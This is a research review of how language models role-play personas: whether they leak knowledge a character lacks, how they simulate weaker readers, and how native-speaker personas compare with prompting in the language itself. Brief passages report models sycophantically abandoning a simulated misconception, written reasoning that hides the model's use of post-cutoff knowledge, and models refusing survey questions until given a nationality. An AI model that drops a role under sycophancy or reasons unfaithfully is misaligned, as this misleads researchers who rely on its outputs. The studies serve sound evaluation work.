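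Net use also depended on the companion's question. It was 81.7 points when the companion asked what the people had said, but still 52.7 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50.1 when the companion asked what to do next. Zhang also had four of the models choose between two places to search. Changing which place the foreign sentence mentioned raised the choice of that place by 54.7 points. This is closer to Yuan and colleagues' task, because the model only has to choose between two options and doesn't have to claim it understood anything.

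In a second set of scenes, with invented characters and a much sparser prompt, net use for unknown languages was lower, averaging 35.6 points, but it varied widely between models. Gemma-4-31B never used the foreign speech, while Nemotron-3-Nano scored 66.4 points. GLM-4.7-Flash scored 71.1, even though it now correctly answered every question about what the character understood.

### Models that kept to the role

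Zhang also tested six proprietary models and one large open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the question of what was said. The table gives their net use under each way of stating the limit. For control scenes in which the character does speak the language, the last column gives how often the model passed on what the character was allowed to know.

| Model | Net use, list of languages only | Net use, flag on the speech | Net use, sentence denying the language | Permitted use (%) |
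|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 99.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 35.8 | 21.7 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 43.4 | 21.2 | 93.8 |

Five of the six proprietary models almost never used the foreign speech, even when the prompt contained only a list of languages. The smaller open-weight models scored 82 points on the same question. In the control scenes, these five proprietary models passed on nearly everything the character could understand, which rules out the explanation that they are just evasive. They also knew the languages. When Zhang asked for a translation, every proprietary model got both the object and the place right at least 92% of the time.

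Claude Sonnet 5.5 is the exception, and its result depended on how much it reasoned before replying. Zhang had set the proprietary models to the least reasoning they allow. With high reasoning effort, Sonnet's net use with the list of languages fell from 26.0 points to 3.0, and it still relayed everything that was permitted. Reasoning didn't help the open-weight models in the same way. In the seven that Zhang could compare, turning it on changed net use of foreign speech by 0.8 points on average. GLM-4.7-Flash worsened from 63 to 89 points. In one case its reasoning described two people gossiping "in a language he doesn't understand", but its reply still gave the wallet's location.

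Model size doesn't reliably predict net use either. Within the Qwen3.5 family, net use rose from 13.9 points in a model with 0.8 billion parameters to 82.7 in one with 9 billion. The smallest models may leak less because they understand less of what they read, not because they play the role better. Net use rose similarly in the Gemma-4 family, from 12.8 points to 69.7, but fell to 45.7 in the largest model, and to 3.1 when the speech carried a flag saying that the character had not understood it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is far larger than any of these models but did no better than they did when given only a list of languages. The results for proprietary models rule out a general inability, so the difference presumably comes from training, but their makers haven't published how they trained them.

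These successes came in short scenes that each hide a single fact. Some models that otherwise complied also began to leak when Zhang presented similar information in a different format. Still, GPT-6 Sol's 0.2 points are evidence against the claim that language models cannot play a person who doesn't understand Spanish.

### Taking the foreign text away

Zhang suggests that the models use languages their characters don't know because of their training text. Novels often translate foreign speech, and narrators report what the characters failed to notice, so a model that uses information its character lacks is continuing a scene in a familiar way. When Zhang asked the open-weight models to write the character's line as the author of the scene, rather than to be the character, net use fell only from 82 points to 76, which fits this explanation well. Playing a role seems to be much the same task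 for these models as writing dialogue.

If so, the models need to start from the character's knowledge, and Zhang tried several ways to make them do this. Adding a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered net use by about 20 points, but the characters also shared less of what they did know. Telling the model to list what the character could perceive and understand, and then to answer from the list, worked better and cut net use by 64.7% on average. This method failed when the list was wrong, and for foreign speech GLM-4.7-Flash wrote the hidden object or place into 91% of its lists.

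Across six models, having the model filter the scene for itself nearly eliminated the use of foreign speech but also lowered permitted use by 28.6 points. Qwen3.8-27B reduced a Japanese remark to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character understood Japanese.

Only keeping the foreign sentence out of the prompt worked for every model. The game's software replaced it with a statement that someone had said something in that language, which is what the character would have noticed. This reduced average net use from 60.7 points to zero across speech in unknown languages and the other kinds of hidden information Zhang tested, with no loss of permitted information.

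A game developer can do this easily, but a psycholinguist who wants to know how a Dutch speaker reacts to *niao* can't, because the prompt has to include the foreign word. The nearest equivalent is to use words that mean nothing in any language, as in the shape task. The model's knowledge of Chinese then can't affect the answers, but the experiment no longer tests whether a model playing the persona can ignore that knowledge.

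### What a persona admits and what its answers use

If a model told it speaks no Spanish repeats the content of a Spanish sentence, its answer shows that it used its knowledge of Spanish. That knowledge can also influence an answer without appearing in it, which is the greater worry when the answer is a rating or a choice between "positive" and "negative".

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, looked for this influence in simulated consumer surveys. They chose obscure but real items, such as food additives and small brands, and invented a similar-looking name for each. For example, they paired psyllium husk, a dietary supplement, with "Psyllyer humb". They discarded any invented name that a model claimed to recognise. They then described a persona with little knowledge of the field, said in the prompt that this person had never heard of the item, and asked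 for a rating from 1 to 7. Someone who has never heard of either name should rate the two about the same.

In a separate test that asked two models directly, neither persona claimed to know a real item in any of the 96 questions per model. The ratings were less consistent with ignorance. Real items with a good record scored an average of 0.32 points higher than their invented twins across 88 pairs and five commercial models. The difference ranged from 0.19 to 0.41 by model, and 72 of the 88 real items scored higher than their twins.

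Items with a bad record scored on average only 0.08 points above their twins, which looks like no effect. Lee and colleagues then split the items by the kind of question. Household chemicals and food additives, where the question was about the documented hazard, scored 0.36 points below their twins. Brands and civic organisations, where the question was less direct, scored 0.44 points above, perhaps because a real company sounds more trustworthy than a nonexistent one even when its record is poor. The researchers made this split after seeing the average, so it needs confirming, but it shows how two opposite effects could nearly cancel out in an average.

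An influence of 0.32 points on a seven-point scale is small. In a part of the experiment without the "never heard of it" sentence, low-knowledge personas rated the favourable real items 3.89 on average and the twins 3.37, while expert personas rated the real items 5.51. So even without that sentence, describing someone uninformed removed most of what the model's knowledge would have added. Some of the remaining difference may be legitimate, because a person who has never heard of psyllium husk still knows what a husk is and might well prefer it to a humb. Lee and colleagues had no ratings from real people with low knowledge, and say they can't separate such inferences from leaked knowledge.

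In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap between what characters say they know and how they answer. They had six models play 40 real and fictional characters and asked about things those characters could not know, such as modern inventions. GPT-5.5 correctly denied knowing the thing in 86.9% of cases, but declined to answer only 45.2% of the time when a multiple-choice question about it offered that option. The corresponding figures for Gemini 3.5 Flash were 94.0% and 64.4%. The denial rates may overstate how well the models did, since a model that always said "no" would have scored 100%. Han and colleagues also checked whether the models had the knowledge or were only guessing. In 519 cases, GPT-5.5 denied knowing someone or something and then answered a question about it correctly. When it played that person or thing, it answered a further question about the same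 subject correctly in 510 of those cases.

Neither of these studies could compare pretended ignorance with real ignorance. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with forecasts, because a model cannot know the outcome of an event that happened after its training data ends. The study used nine models and 477 questions, some resolved before any of the models' training data ended and some after all the models' training data had ended. The researchers told the models to use only what was known before January 2023. If the models could set aside what they knew, they should have forecast both sets equally well.

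The models did better on questions whose outcomes they had probably seen than on later ones, and the instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two sets. The later questions might just have been harder, so Li and colleagues looked at events from the last quarter of 2024, which fell within the training period of DeepSeek-V3.2 but not of GPT-5.1. They scored forecasts by the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, so a lower score is better and always saying 50% scores 0.25. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 on the same questions, although the two did about equally well on events that neither could have known.

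The models' written reasoning showed little sign of this. More than 98% of the reasoning that Li and colleagues checked contained no reference to anything after the cutoff date. Models trained specifically to reason made slightly fewer such references than the others but had larger gaps. If the same holds for languages, the absence of Chinese from a "Dutch" model's reasoning would not show whether the model had translated the word.

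Better prompts can help. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that a model keeps to an imposed cutoff date better when prompted to recall relevant knowledge before answering than when asked for a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning. This method resembles Zhang's successful use of listing what a character can perceive, and may be worth copying in language experiments. But *Simulated Ignorance Fails* gives reason not to judge such a prompt by how convincing the output looks.

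### Imitating a weaker reader

People who don't know something usually make mistakes, and they make particular mistakes at particular rates. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, had unusually good data for comparison: nearly 72,000 answers to reading-comprehension questions from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. They asked six models to answer as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader and told them that the student may not always be right. The texts and questions were in Norwegian.

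The pupils answered 69% of the questions correctly. The models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%, with the newest, Gemini-3.7-Flash, scoring highest. Random guessing would have scored 38%, but its spread of individual scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was. Writing the whole prompt in Norwegian barely changed the scores. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the two models Yuan and colleagues used, fell from 96.6% to 96.3%, and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite fell from 97.2% to 96.9%.

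The instruction that a child "may not always answer correctly" doesn't specify how often to fail, so Balog and Bakken told two of the models to play a below-average reader who gets about two in three questions right. This had little effect on Llama, whose average stayed 27.7 points away from the pupils'. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite's average came within 7.3 points, but the questions that were hard for it only weakly matched those that were hard for the pupils. The correlation in question difficulty was 0.34, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.90 between one half of the pupils and the other.

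As in Zhang's experiment, withholding information from the model worked better than asking it to act as though it didn't have that information. Balog and Bakken had the models pick out four facts from each text and then answer without seeing the text again. This brought Llama's average to within 3.7 points of the pupils' and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite's to within 3.1. Keeping four facts at random from a longer list worked about as well, so the improvement came from limiting how much information the model had. However, the correlations with the pupils' difficulties stayed near 0.3, because the additional questions the models got wrong were still mostly not the ones that ten-year-olds find hard.

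Pretended ignorance can also wear off during a conversation. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that models can at first convincingly play a student with a particular misconception. After feedback, they drop the misconception and solve the problem from their own knowledge, almost as readily when the feedback doesn't address the misconception as when it does. When the companion and the character in Zhang's experiment exchanged four neutral remarks before the question about the foreign speech, net use in the four models rose from 42.6 points to 58.2. If an experimenter asks a "monolingual" model a hundred questions in one conversation, the model may therefore keep to that role less well by the end than at the start.

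### What the no-other-language clause can do

Telling a model that it speaks no other language probably has some effect, and may limit comprehension more than any other part of the instruction. In Zhang's experiment, listing the character's languages barely changed how much open-weight models used a language the character lacked, while a sentence denying that language halved its use. By analogy, "you are a native speaker of Dutch" should do little to stop a model from reading Chinese, and "you do not speak Chinese" should do more. Yuan and colleagues' wording is between the two, since it denies every other language without naming any. Models can easily work out that Chinese is one of the "other" languages, but in Zhang's experiment their correct conclusions about the character often didn't affect what the character said. Naming the languages that the persona lacks might work better, though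 nobody seems to have compared the two wordings.

The instruction probably works only partly, at best, on models like those in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. Zhang's open-weight models are newer, and all of them leaked heavily when the prompt only listed the character's languages. This makes it more plausible that Llama's Mandarin persona was reading the Dutch words, and less plausible that any "monolingual" persona in Yuan's experiment scored like a speaker who doesn't understand the other language.

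The strongest models might do much better. If GPT-6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the Mandarin speaker, it might well say that it didn't recognise the Dutch words. That answer would be enough for a game or a language tutor, but it is less useful in the valence task, where the model has to choose between positive and negative. A model that has understood the word but is withholding its meaning could pick at random, give the answer it would expect from someone who didn't know the word, or let the meaning influence its choice slightly, as seems to have happened in Lee and colleagues' ratings.

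Zhang's test counts only the objects and places that a reply mentions, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities, but Lee and colleagues' method could. A researcher would pair each real Chinese word with an invented one that sounds equally pleasant to Dutch speakers, then ask a model playing a Dutch monolingual to rate both. If words with pleasant meanings still scored above their invented partners and words with unpleasant meanings scored below, the model would be using its knowledge of Chinese, even if it denied having any.

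## Does posing as a native speaker give the same answers as working in the language?

Researchers can try to make a model give advice as a Korean speaker would in two ways. They can translate the question into Korean, let the model reply in Korean, and translate the reply into English, or they can keep everything in English and tell the model that it is a native Korean speaker. The persona takes far less work, and translation would be unnecessary if both methods gave the same answers.

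Won and Hu compared posing as a native speaker with working in the language and found that the answers differ. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) found that a persona made a model's English answers more like the ones it gives in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. This doesn't contradict Won and Hu's result, because the two studies used very different personas and compared the answers with different things.

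### Six hundred requests for advice

Won and Hu took 600 questions from Interpersonal Skills Stack Exchange, an English-language forum, 150 each about work, friends, relationships and family. One user, for example, wants a teammate to stop replying to emails meant for other people. The experiment covered eight models and 13 languages, including English.

On the native-language route, a translation program put the question into the target language. The model answered in that language and then translated its own answer into English. On the persona route, the model received the original English question, a sentence such as "You are a native Korean speaker", and an instruction to answer in English. The experiment had no system prompt, so the persona sentence was part of the user's message. The models also answered the English questions without a persona, a control that Yuan and colleagues' experiment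 lacked.

To measure style, Won and Hu counted words in 12 categories, such as positive tone and conflict. They also had GPT-4o rate each answer from 1 to 5 on directness, formality, emotional expressiveness, concreteness and social attunement (attention to people's feelings and relationships). To measure practical guidance, they had GPT-4o rate how strongly each answer used each of eight techniques from research on behaviour change, including setting goals, planning steps and pointing out consequences.

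In a separate forced-choice task, the model picked one of three actions: confrontation (raising the issue directly with the other person or someone in authority), disengagement (reducing or delaying contact), or redirection (less direct approaches, such as mediation or compromise).

In one example, a user's boyfriend answers all criticism with "I didn't mean to". On the Korean route, GPT-5.5 drafted a message saying the user hoped he would not hear the criticism as an attack. With the Korean persona, it drafted one telling him to take responsibility and stop defending himself. In the forced choice, it picked redirection on the Korean route but confrontation when given the persona.

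### How often the models chose confrontation

In English without a persona, the models chose confrontation for 34.1% of the questions. The table gives the percentages for the other conditions. In the middle condition, the models read the question in the target language but were told to answer in English.

| Languages | Native-language route | Question in the language, answer in English | Persona |
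|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 28.8 | 30.1 | 32.3 |
| Japanese, Korean, Chinese | 23.0 | 25.0 | 28.0 |
| Arabic, Persian, Turkish | 27.5 | 28.7 | 31.5 |
| Spanish, Italian, Portuguese | 30.7 | 32.2 | 33.4 |
| German, Dutch, Swedish | 34.1 | 35.1 | 37.0 |

Working in the language lowered confrontation by 5.3 points on average, and the native-speaker persona lowered it by 1.8, about a third as much. Won and Hu mark the 1.8-point drop as statistically significant in a chart but not in the corresponding table, so it is not entirely certain that the persona affected the average.

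The true fraction may be a little smaller, because translating a question can change it. To check this, Won and Hu translated the questions into each language and back into English, then had the models answer in English. Confrontation rose to 35.4%. Working in the language lowered it by 6.6 points from that level, and the persona's 1.8 points would be 27% of that reduction.

The average also combines very different results. For the East Asian languages, the persona produced more than half of the change (6.1 of 11.1 points). For German, Dutch and Swedish, working in the language gave the same confrontation rate as English, while the persona raised it to 37.0%. A researcher who relied on personas would therefore report a difference from English that does not appear when the model works in these languages.

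Comparisons between personas matched the native-language results much better. The personas put the four groups in the same order, and the gap between the East Asian and Germanic groups was nearly as large (9.0 points, compared with 11.1). Every persona answered the same English questions, so the gap must come from the language named in the prompt. With about 14,000 choices in each group, chance is not a plausible explanation. This is clearer evidence that a language identity changes a model's answers than Yuan and colleagues had, because their prompts changed language along with the persona. It doesn't show that the change is realistic, because English texts often describe East Asians as indirect, and a model could produce the same order from that stereotype.

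The language of the question seems to have a larger effect than the stated identity. In the middle condition, where models read the question in the target language but were told to answer in English, confrontation fell by 4.0 points, three-quarters of the effect of the full native-language route. Translation of the answers can't explain this drop, because the models chose from the same three English labels in every condition. The result also makes the confound in Yuan and colleagues' experiment look more serious, since switching the system prompt from Dutch to English may have mattered more than switching the identity from monolingual to bilingual.

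The gap between the routes also depends on the model. For four of the eight models, the two routes gave confrontation rates within 1.5 points of each other. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gap, choosing confrontation 19.3% of the time on the native-language route and 30.4% with the persona. GPT-5.5 was next, with 29.4% and 36.8%. Both models were among the most capable in the experiment, so there is no sign that the routes converge as models improve.

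### Warmer words and less practical help

Advice written under the native-speaker persona used more words expressing affiliation and had a more positive tone than advice produced by working in the native language. But it was also less concrete, less formal and less attentive to the relationship, and it gave the user less help with what to do next.

On several of these measures, the persona moved answers further from the English baseline than the native-language route did. Won and Hu report the differences in standardised units, so measures with different scales can be compared. Practical guidance fell by 0.54 on the native-language route and by 0.98 with the persona. Social attunement fell by 0.38 and 0.59 respectively. Tentative wording fell about equally on both routes (0.21 and 0.19), while positive tone rose by 0.18 with the persona and stayed the same on the native-language route.

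A researcher therefore can't correct for the persona with a single multiplier. Tripling its effect would give roughly the right average for confrontation but make the error in practical guidance much larger. The right correction would also depend on the model. With GPT-4o, the persona lowered practical guidance by 1.30, while the native-language route lowered it by only 0.34. With Claude Opus 4.6, the persona lowered it by 0.15, slightly less than the 0.23 for the native-language route, although this model had the largest gap in the forced choice.

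Some of the difference in guidance may come from length. In the German and Dutch examples that Won and Hu print, the native-language answer is longer than the persona answer, and a longer answer has more room for plans and consequences.

### Translation and the automatic judge

Poor translations of the questions could have made the persona and native-language routes look more different than they are. Won and Hu therefore repeated the analysis with only the questions that were almost unchanged when translated back into English. This left 4,015 of 7,200 combinations of question and language, from 139 for Japanese to 463 for Spanish. In the full data, the persona had led to more confrontation than the native-language route in most languages. In the smaller set, the differences in confrontation and redirection kept their direction in all 12 languages, as did all 96 comparisons of practical guidance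 and 59 of the 60 comparisons of GPT-4o's style ratings.

This check covers the questions, but the native-language answers were also translated, and translation affects style. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell original English speeches in the European Parliament from speeches that people had translated into English. It was right 99.4% of the time, using features such as sentence length, pronouns and small grammatical words. Some of the stylistic differences in Won and Hu's data may therefore be differences between translated and original English. Translating the persona's answers into Korean and back would make the comparison fairer. The forced choice doesn't have this problem, so it is the stronger evidence.

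The style and guidance ratings also depend on GPT-4o, one of the eight models that produced the advice. Won and Hu had a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, rate three models' answers to 100 of the questions. The two judges agreed on the direction of all five overall differences in style and seven of the eight in guidance. On the eighth, feedback on the user's behaviour, the second judge found no clear difference. Two other wordings of the persona sentence also led to more confrontation than the native-language route.

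None of these checks involves Korean, Dutch or Persian speakers, so they can't show which approach comes closer to what real speakers would say. The questions also come from an English-language forum, so even the translated ones may describe problems as English speakers see them.

### Making English answers resemble German ones

Manev studied factual questions. A model's answer to these can depend on the language even when the facts don't, most easily when more than one answer is right. For instance, the chess champion Boris Spassky was born in Leningrad and later became a French citizen, so a model could reasonably name either Russia or France as his country.

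Manev asked Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, each question ten times at each of two temperatures and recorded how often each answer came up. Manev tried to make the English answers follow the same pattern as the German, Spanish or Bulgarian answers, and one of the methods was a persona.

Manev measured success with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares how often each answer occurs in two sets of responses. The distance is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the sets share no answers. Suppose the model always answers "Russia" in English. If it answers "Russia" seven times and "France" three times in German, the distance is 0.41. If it gives each answer five times in German, the distance is 0.56.

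The test used questions that Gemma answered differently in English and in the target language. Manev built three sets that allow different amounts of overlap between the two languages' answers. The strict set allows none, which left about eight subjects per language, while the other two have about 25. The broad set also keeps pairs of identical answers. The table gives the distance from the target-language answers without and with the persona.

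| Target language | Strict set | Middle set | Broad set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.853 → 0.790 | 0.583 → 0.490 | 0.484 → 0.394 |
| German | 0.784 → 0.683 | 0.524 → 0.396 | 0.479 → 0.438 |
| Spanish | 0.778 → 0.684 | 0.466 → 0.411 | 0.423 → 0.468 |

The persona brought the English answers closer in eight of the nine comparisons and moved them further away in the other, the broad Spanish set. Three of the eight improvements were statistically significant, two for Bulgarian and one for German. The average distance across all nine comparisons fell from 0.60 to 0.53, or about 12%. Two sets of ten answers to the same question will differ somewhat by chance, so the distance couldn't have fallen to zero. But chance alone would typically give a distance of about 0.15 when two answers are equally likely, so most of the gap remained.

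This is the part of Manev's study that most resembles Won and Hu's, because both use the model's answers in the language itself as the standard. Here too, the persona moved the model's answers only a modest part of the way toward that standard.

On ordinary facts, which had not shown the problem, the persona changed the distance by an average of only 0.0034. This is reassuring for anyone worried that a persona will make a model get facts wrong, but there was little room for change because many ordinary facts, such as the capital of Azerbaijan, have the same right answer in any language.

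### Dinner at seven or at ten

Manev's persona had a much larger effect in a second test, which used 50 everyday scenarios for each target language. All were in English, addressed the model as "you", and offered two choices. In one scenario for Spanish, the model chooses between having dinner at around seven and at around ten in the evening. In one for German, it chooses between putting empty plastic bottles in the recycling bin at home and returning them to the shop for the deposit.

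Without a persona, Gemma chose the option typical of the target country 32.7% of the time, ranging from 20% for Spain to 46% for Bulgaria. With the persona, it did so 86% of the time, or in 43 of the 50 scenarios for each country. Manev also tried altering the model's internal activity and training it further, using the differences in its factual answers as a guide. Neither method changed its choices in the scenarios much.

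The increase is impressive, but the scenarios made it easier to achieve. Manev had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, draft highly typical and occasionally stereotypical questions, then reviewed them by hand. Without a persona, the question doesn't specify where "you" live, so dinner at seven is a good answer. The persona supplies the country, and the model then has to match what people there usually do.

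Manev also didn't test Gemma on these scenarios in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The 86.0% result shows that the persona makes Gemma choose the typical Spanish option, but it doesn't show whether Gemma would choose it as often when asked in Spanish.

### A country in the prompt, or only a language

Gemma would probably choose the local option less often in Spanish. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) compared questions in a local language with questions that named the country. When they asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered "orange", but when they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", the usual colour there.

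They found the same gap in a larger test where each question had a local option and an American one. When the language was the only clue to the culture, Gemma 2 9B chose the local option 55% to 62% of the time for France, Russia, Turkey and Bangladesh. When the prompt also named the country, with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", it did so 86% to 91% of the time. Naming the country also made the stories that models wrote more alike and more stereotyped. A persona that names a country can therefore give answers that are too typical compared with those from prompts in the native language, and a test that counts typical answers would score this as success.

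Manev's persona specifies a country but not which language the person speaks. It begins "Adopt the perspective of a typical person born, raised, and currently living in" Germany, Spain or Bulgaria. It then grounds the person's worldview, knowledge and expectations entirely in that country's culture, and instructs the model to answer as a typical person from that country would, even in English. The persona is about 50 words long, while Won and Hu's sentence has six words and mentions neither a country nor a culture.

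The amount of detail in a persona seems to affect how much the prompt's language adds to the variety of answers. In *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) used a thin persona ("You are a Chinese-speaking assistant") and a richer one with a name, a birthplace and a favourite food. They made English-, Chinese- and Japanese-speaking versions of each and asked about disputed social norms, such as whether people should feel obliged to attend family reunions. They wrote some prompts entirely in English and others in the persona's own language. The score is 0 if the three versions always choose the same answer and rises as their answers vary more.

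Llama-3.3-70B, one of the two models in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, scored 0.05 for variety with ordinary English prompts. With the thin persona, it scored 0.11 in English and 0.26 in the persona's own language. With the richer persona, it scored 0.28 in English and only 0.30 in the persona's language. GPT-4o behaved similarly, but in two smaller models the language made a large difference even with the richer persona. The scores don't measure whether an answer suits the culture, but they fit the other results well. With a thin persona, much of the gain depends on using the persona's language, while in a large model a detailed persona can produce a good part of that gain in English.

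Answers were also more accurate when the prompt was in Chinese. Wang and colleagues asked for the names of people in various professions and had human annotators look up a sample of the Chinese names. With the thin persona, 77 of 105 names belonged to someone in that profession when the prompt was in English, and 92 of 105 when it was in Chinese. The richer persona raised these figures to 85 and 97, so the richer persona in English still produced fewer correct names than the thin persona in Chinese.

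### Which route is closer to real speakers

Working in the language does not automatically give more authentic answers than posing as a native speaker. Valentini and colleagues found that text models write directly in German, Spanish or Greek also has traces of translation, and more of them than the models' English text. A model's Korean advice may therefore be partly English advice in Korean words. If the persona's answer differs from the native-language answer, either or both could be wrong.

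Studies that include human data disagree about whether it is better to have the model pose as a native speaker or work in the language. Kwok, Bravansky and Griffin (2024), in *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model*, had GPT-3.5 simulate the reactions of 7,286 real participants from 15 countries to persuasive news articles. The simulated reactions matched the real ones better when the prompt stated the person's country, but significantly worse when it was written in the person's native language. GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and later models handle most languages much better.

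*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) found that the three largest of its five models handled *taarof* much better in Persian than in English. *Taarof* is an Iranian system of ritual politeness in which, for example, a passenger should insist on paying a taxi driver who offers a free ride. When the scenarios were in English and set in Iran, the five models behaved appropriately in 34% to 42% of the cases that called for *taarof*, about as often as people with no Iranian background (42.3%) and far less often than native Persian speakers (81.8%). Putting the scenarios in Persian raised the three largest models' scores by 25 to 33 points, with DeepSeek V3 reaching 68.6%. Leaving out the mention of Iran made little difference to these three models.

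The type of task may explain why a country name works well in Manev's scenarios but poorly in the *taarof* test. Manev's options spell out the local custom, so the model only has to recognise it. In the *taarof* test, the model has to recognise that a ritual applies and then perform it in its own words. Persian text has many examples of people doing this, whereas English text is more likely to describe the custom from outside. Giving advice is more like the *taarof* test, since nobody tells the model which custom is relevant.

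Even newer models fall well short of matching real speakers, whether an English prompt names the society or the prompt is in the local language. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) had four recent models estimate how people in 90 societies rate everyday behaviour. When an English prompt named the society, the estimated differences between societies were on average less than half as large as those in survey data. Local-language prompts improved accuracy only modestly.

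### What a bare label can do

Won and Hu tested personas close to the native-speaker label that researchers use. The personas kept the four language groups in the same order, so the results support using the label to explore how a model's answers vary between languages. The results don't support using it in place of answers in the language, or to compare a language with English.

Manev's results show that Gemma has learned a good deal about German, Spanish and Bulgarian customs that it doesn't use by default in English, and that a prompt can bring this knowledge out. But they are weak evidence about a bare "native speaker" label, which gives the model much less information. Most native speakers of Spanish live in the Americas, so the label alone doesn't particularly point to customs from Spain, such as eating dinner at ten. The label should work better for Bulgarian, because most of its speakers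 live in one country. An easy way to test both predictions would be to put Won and Hu's sentence before Manev's scenarios, and then present the same scenarios in each language.

Neither study told the model that it spoke no other language. That instruction would contradict the task when the question and answer are in English, because someone who speaks only Korean can't read the question or write the answer. Won and Hu's persona is therefore implicitly a Korean who also knows English. A researcher who wants to simulate a monolingual Korean has to ask the question in Korean.

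## Do answers about values follow the stated identity or the language of the prompt?

Won and Hu found that a Korean persona leads to different advice than a question in Korean, but they did not have advice from Koreans to compare with either. Models' answers about values can be compared with people's answers, because survey organisations have asked thousands of people in dozens of countries the same questions. A researcher can ask a model those questions, vary the stated identity and the language separately, and see whether its answers move closer to those of real people.

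In most of these experiments, naming a country brings a model's answers closer to people's than switching the language does, but a large gap remains either way. The stated identity is always a nationality, not a native language, so the results apply only indirectly to "you are a native speaker of Dutch".

### What the surveys provide

The most common source is the World Values Survey, which began in 1981. Its latest completed wave, from 2017 to 2022, has about 290 questions on subjects such as religion, work and politics. One group of questions asks people to rate how justifiable things like divorce are, from 1 to 10. According to *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025), the national samples are representative for gender, age, education and religion.

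With such data, a researcher can check both the direction and the size of a shift. Suppose a model rates divorce 8 without a persona and 6 when told that it is Turkish. If Turkish respondents average 4, the persona has moved the answer halfway to theirs. If they average 9, it has moved the answer further from theirs.

Many studies also use Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module, which turns 24 questions into six scores, including individualism and power distance (how readily people accept unequal power). Each score includes a constant that the researcher chooses, and nobody has published the constants behind the official country scores. Researchers therefore can't compare a model's score directly with Saudi Arabia's, but they can compare the difference between its Saudi and American personas with the difference between the two countries, because the constants cancel out.

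### Naming the country or switching the language

Some early work varied only the country. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that five models answered most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and that prompts could bring out real cultural differences. But all its prompts were in English, so the results might not hold in other languages.

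Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to marry someone the family has chosen. Each model received each dilemma in English or in the language of the user's country, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other models then scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist).

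When the prompt named the country, switching from English to the local language lowered Claude's score by 0.144 points and raised Gemini's by 0.139. GPT-5.4's score rose by 0.094, which was not statistically significant. Jeripity Venkata concludes that GPT-5.4 follows the stated country regardless of the prompt's language.

That conclusion is too strong, because GPT-5.4's change was two-thirds as large as Gemini's, and a non-significant result isn't evidence of no effect. The other two results are also fairly fragile. A standard correction for testing three models would require a p-value below about 0.017, and Claude's was 0.017 and Gemini's 0.034. Still, Claude and Gemini shifted in opposite directions, whereas they should have shifted the same way if the scoring models simply rated Korean or Hindi prose as more collectivist than English.

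Naming the country had a more consistent effect. In local-language prompts, adding "I am from..." lowered the average score from 3.94 to 3.74. The score fell from 3.95 to 3.50 in Mandarin, though it rose slightly in Portuguese and German. However, the added sentence describes the user, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would answer as an Indian.

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested ten American and ten Chinese models in English and Chinese. The system prompt assigned the model Chinese nationality, American nationality or none. The models rated how justifiable 19 actions from the World Values Survey are, and Haslett and colleagues compared the ratings with those of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents. Their similarity score is 1 when a model and a person have the same pattern of ratings and 0 when the patterns are unrelated.

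All 20 models answered more like the American respondents than the Chinese ones. Without a persona, similarity was about 0.30 higher for the Americans, even though the Chinese respondents were compared with answers given in Chinese. Matching the prompt's language to the respondents raised similarity by 0.042, and matching the persona raised it by 0.038. Using a model from the respondents' country added only 0.008.

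Those coefficients slightly understate the effect, because a switch that brings answers closer to those of Chinese respondents also tends to take them further from those of American respondents. Each switch therefore reduces the models' lean toward American answers by about twice its coefficient, or roughly 0.08. The models still leaned American when both the language and the persona were Chinese. On a second questionnaire, about moral principles, language and persona had even smaller effects (0.017 and 0.014).

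The persona also affected whether models answered at all. Without a persona, five models refused some questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable, in all 20 attempts. Three of those five (Claude Opus 4, ERNIE-4.5 and GPT-4o) answered when given a nationality.

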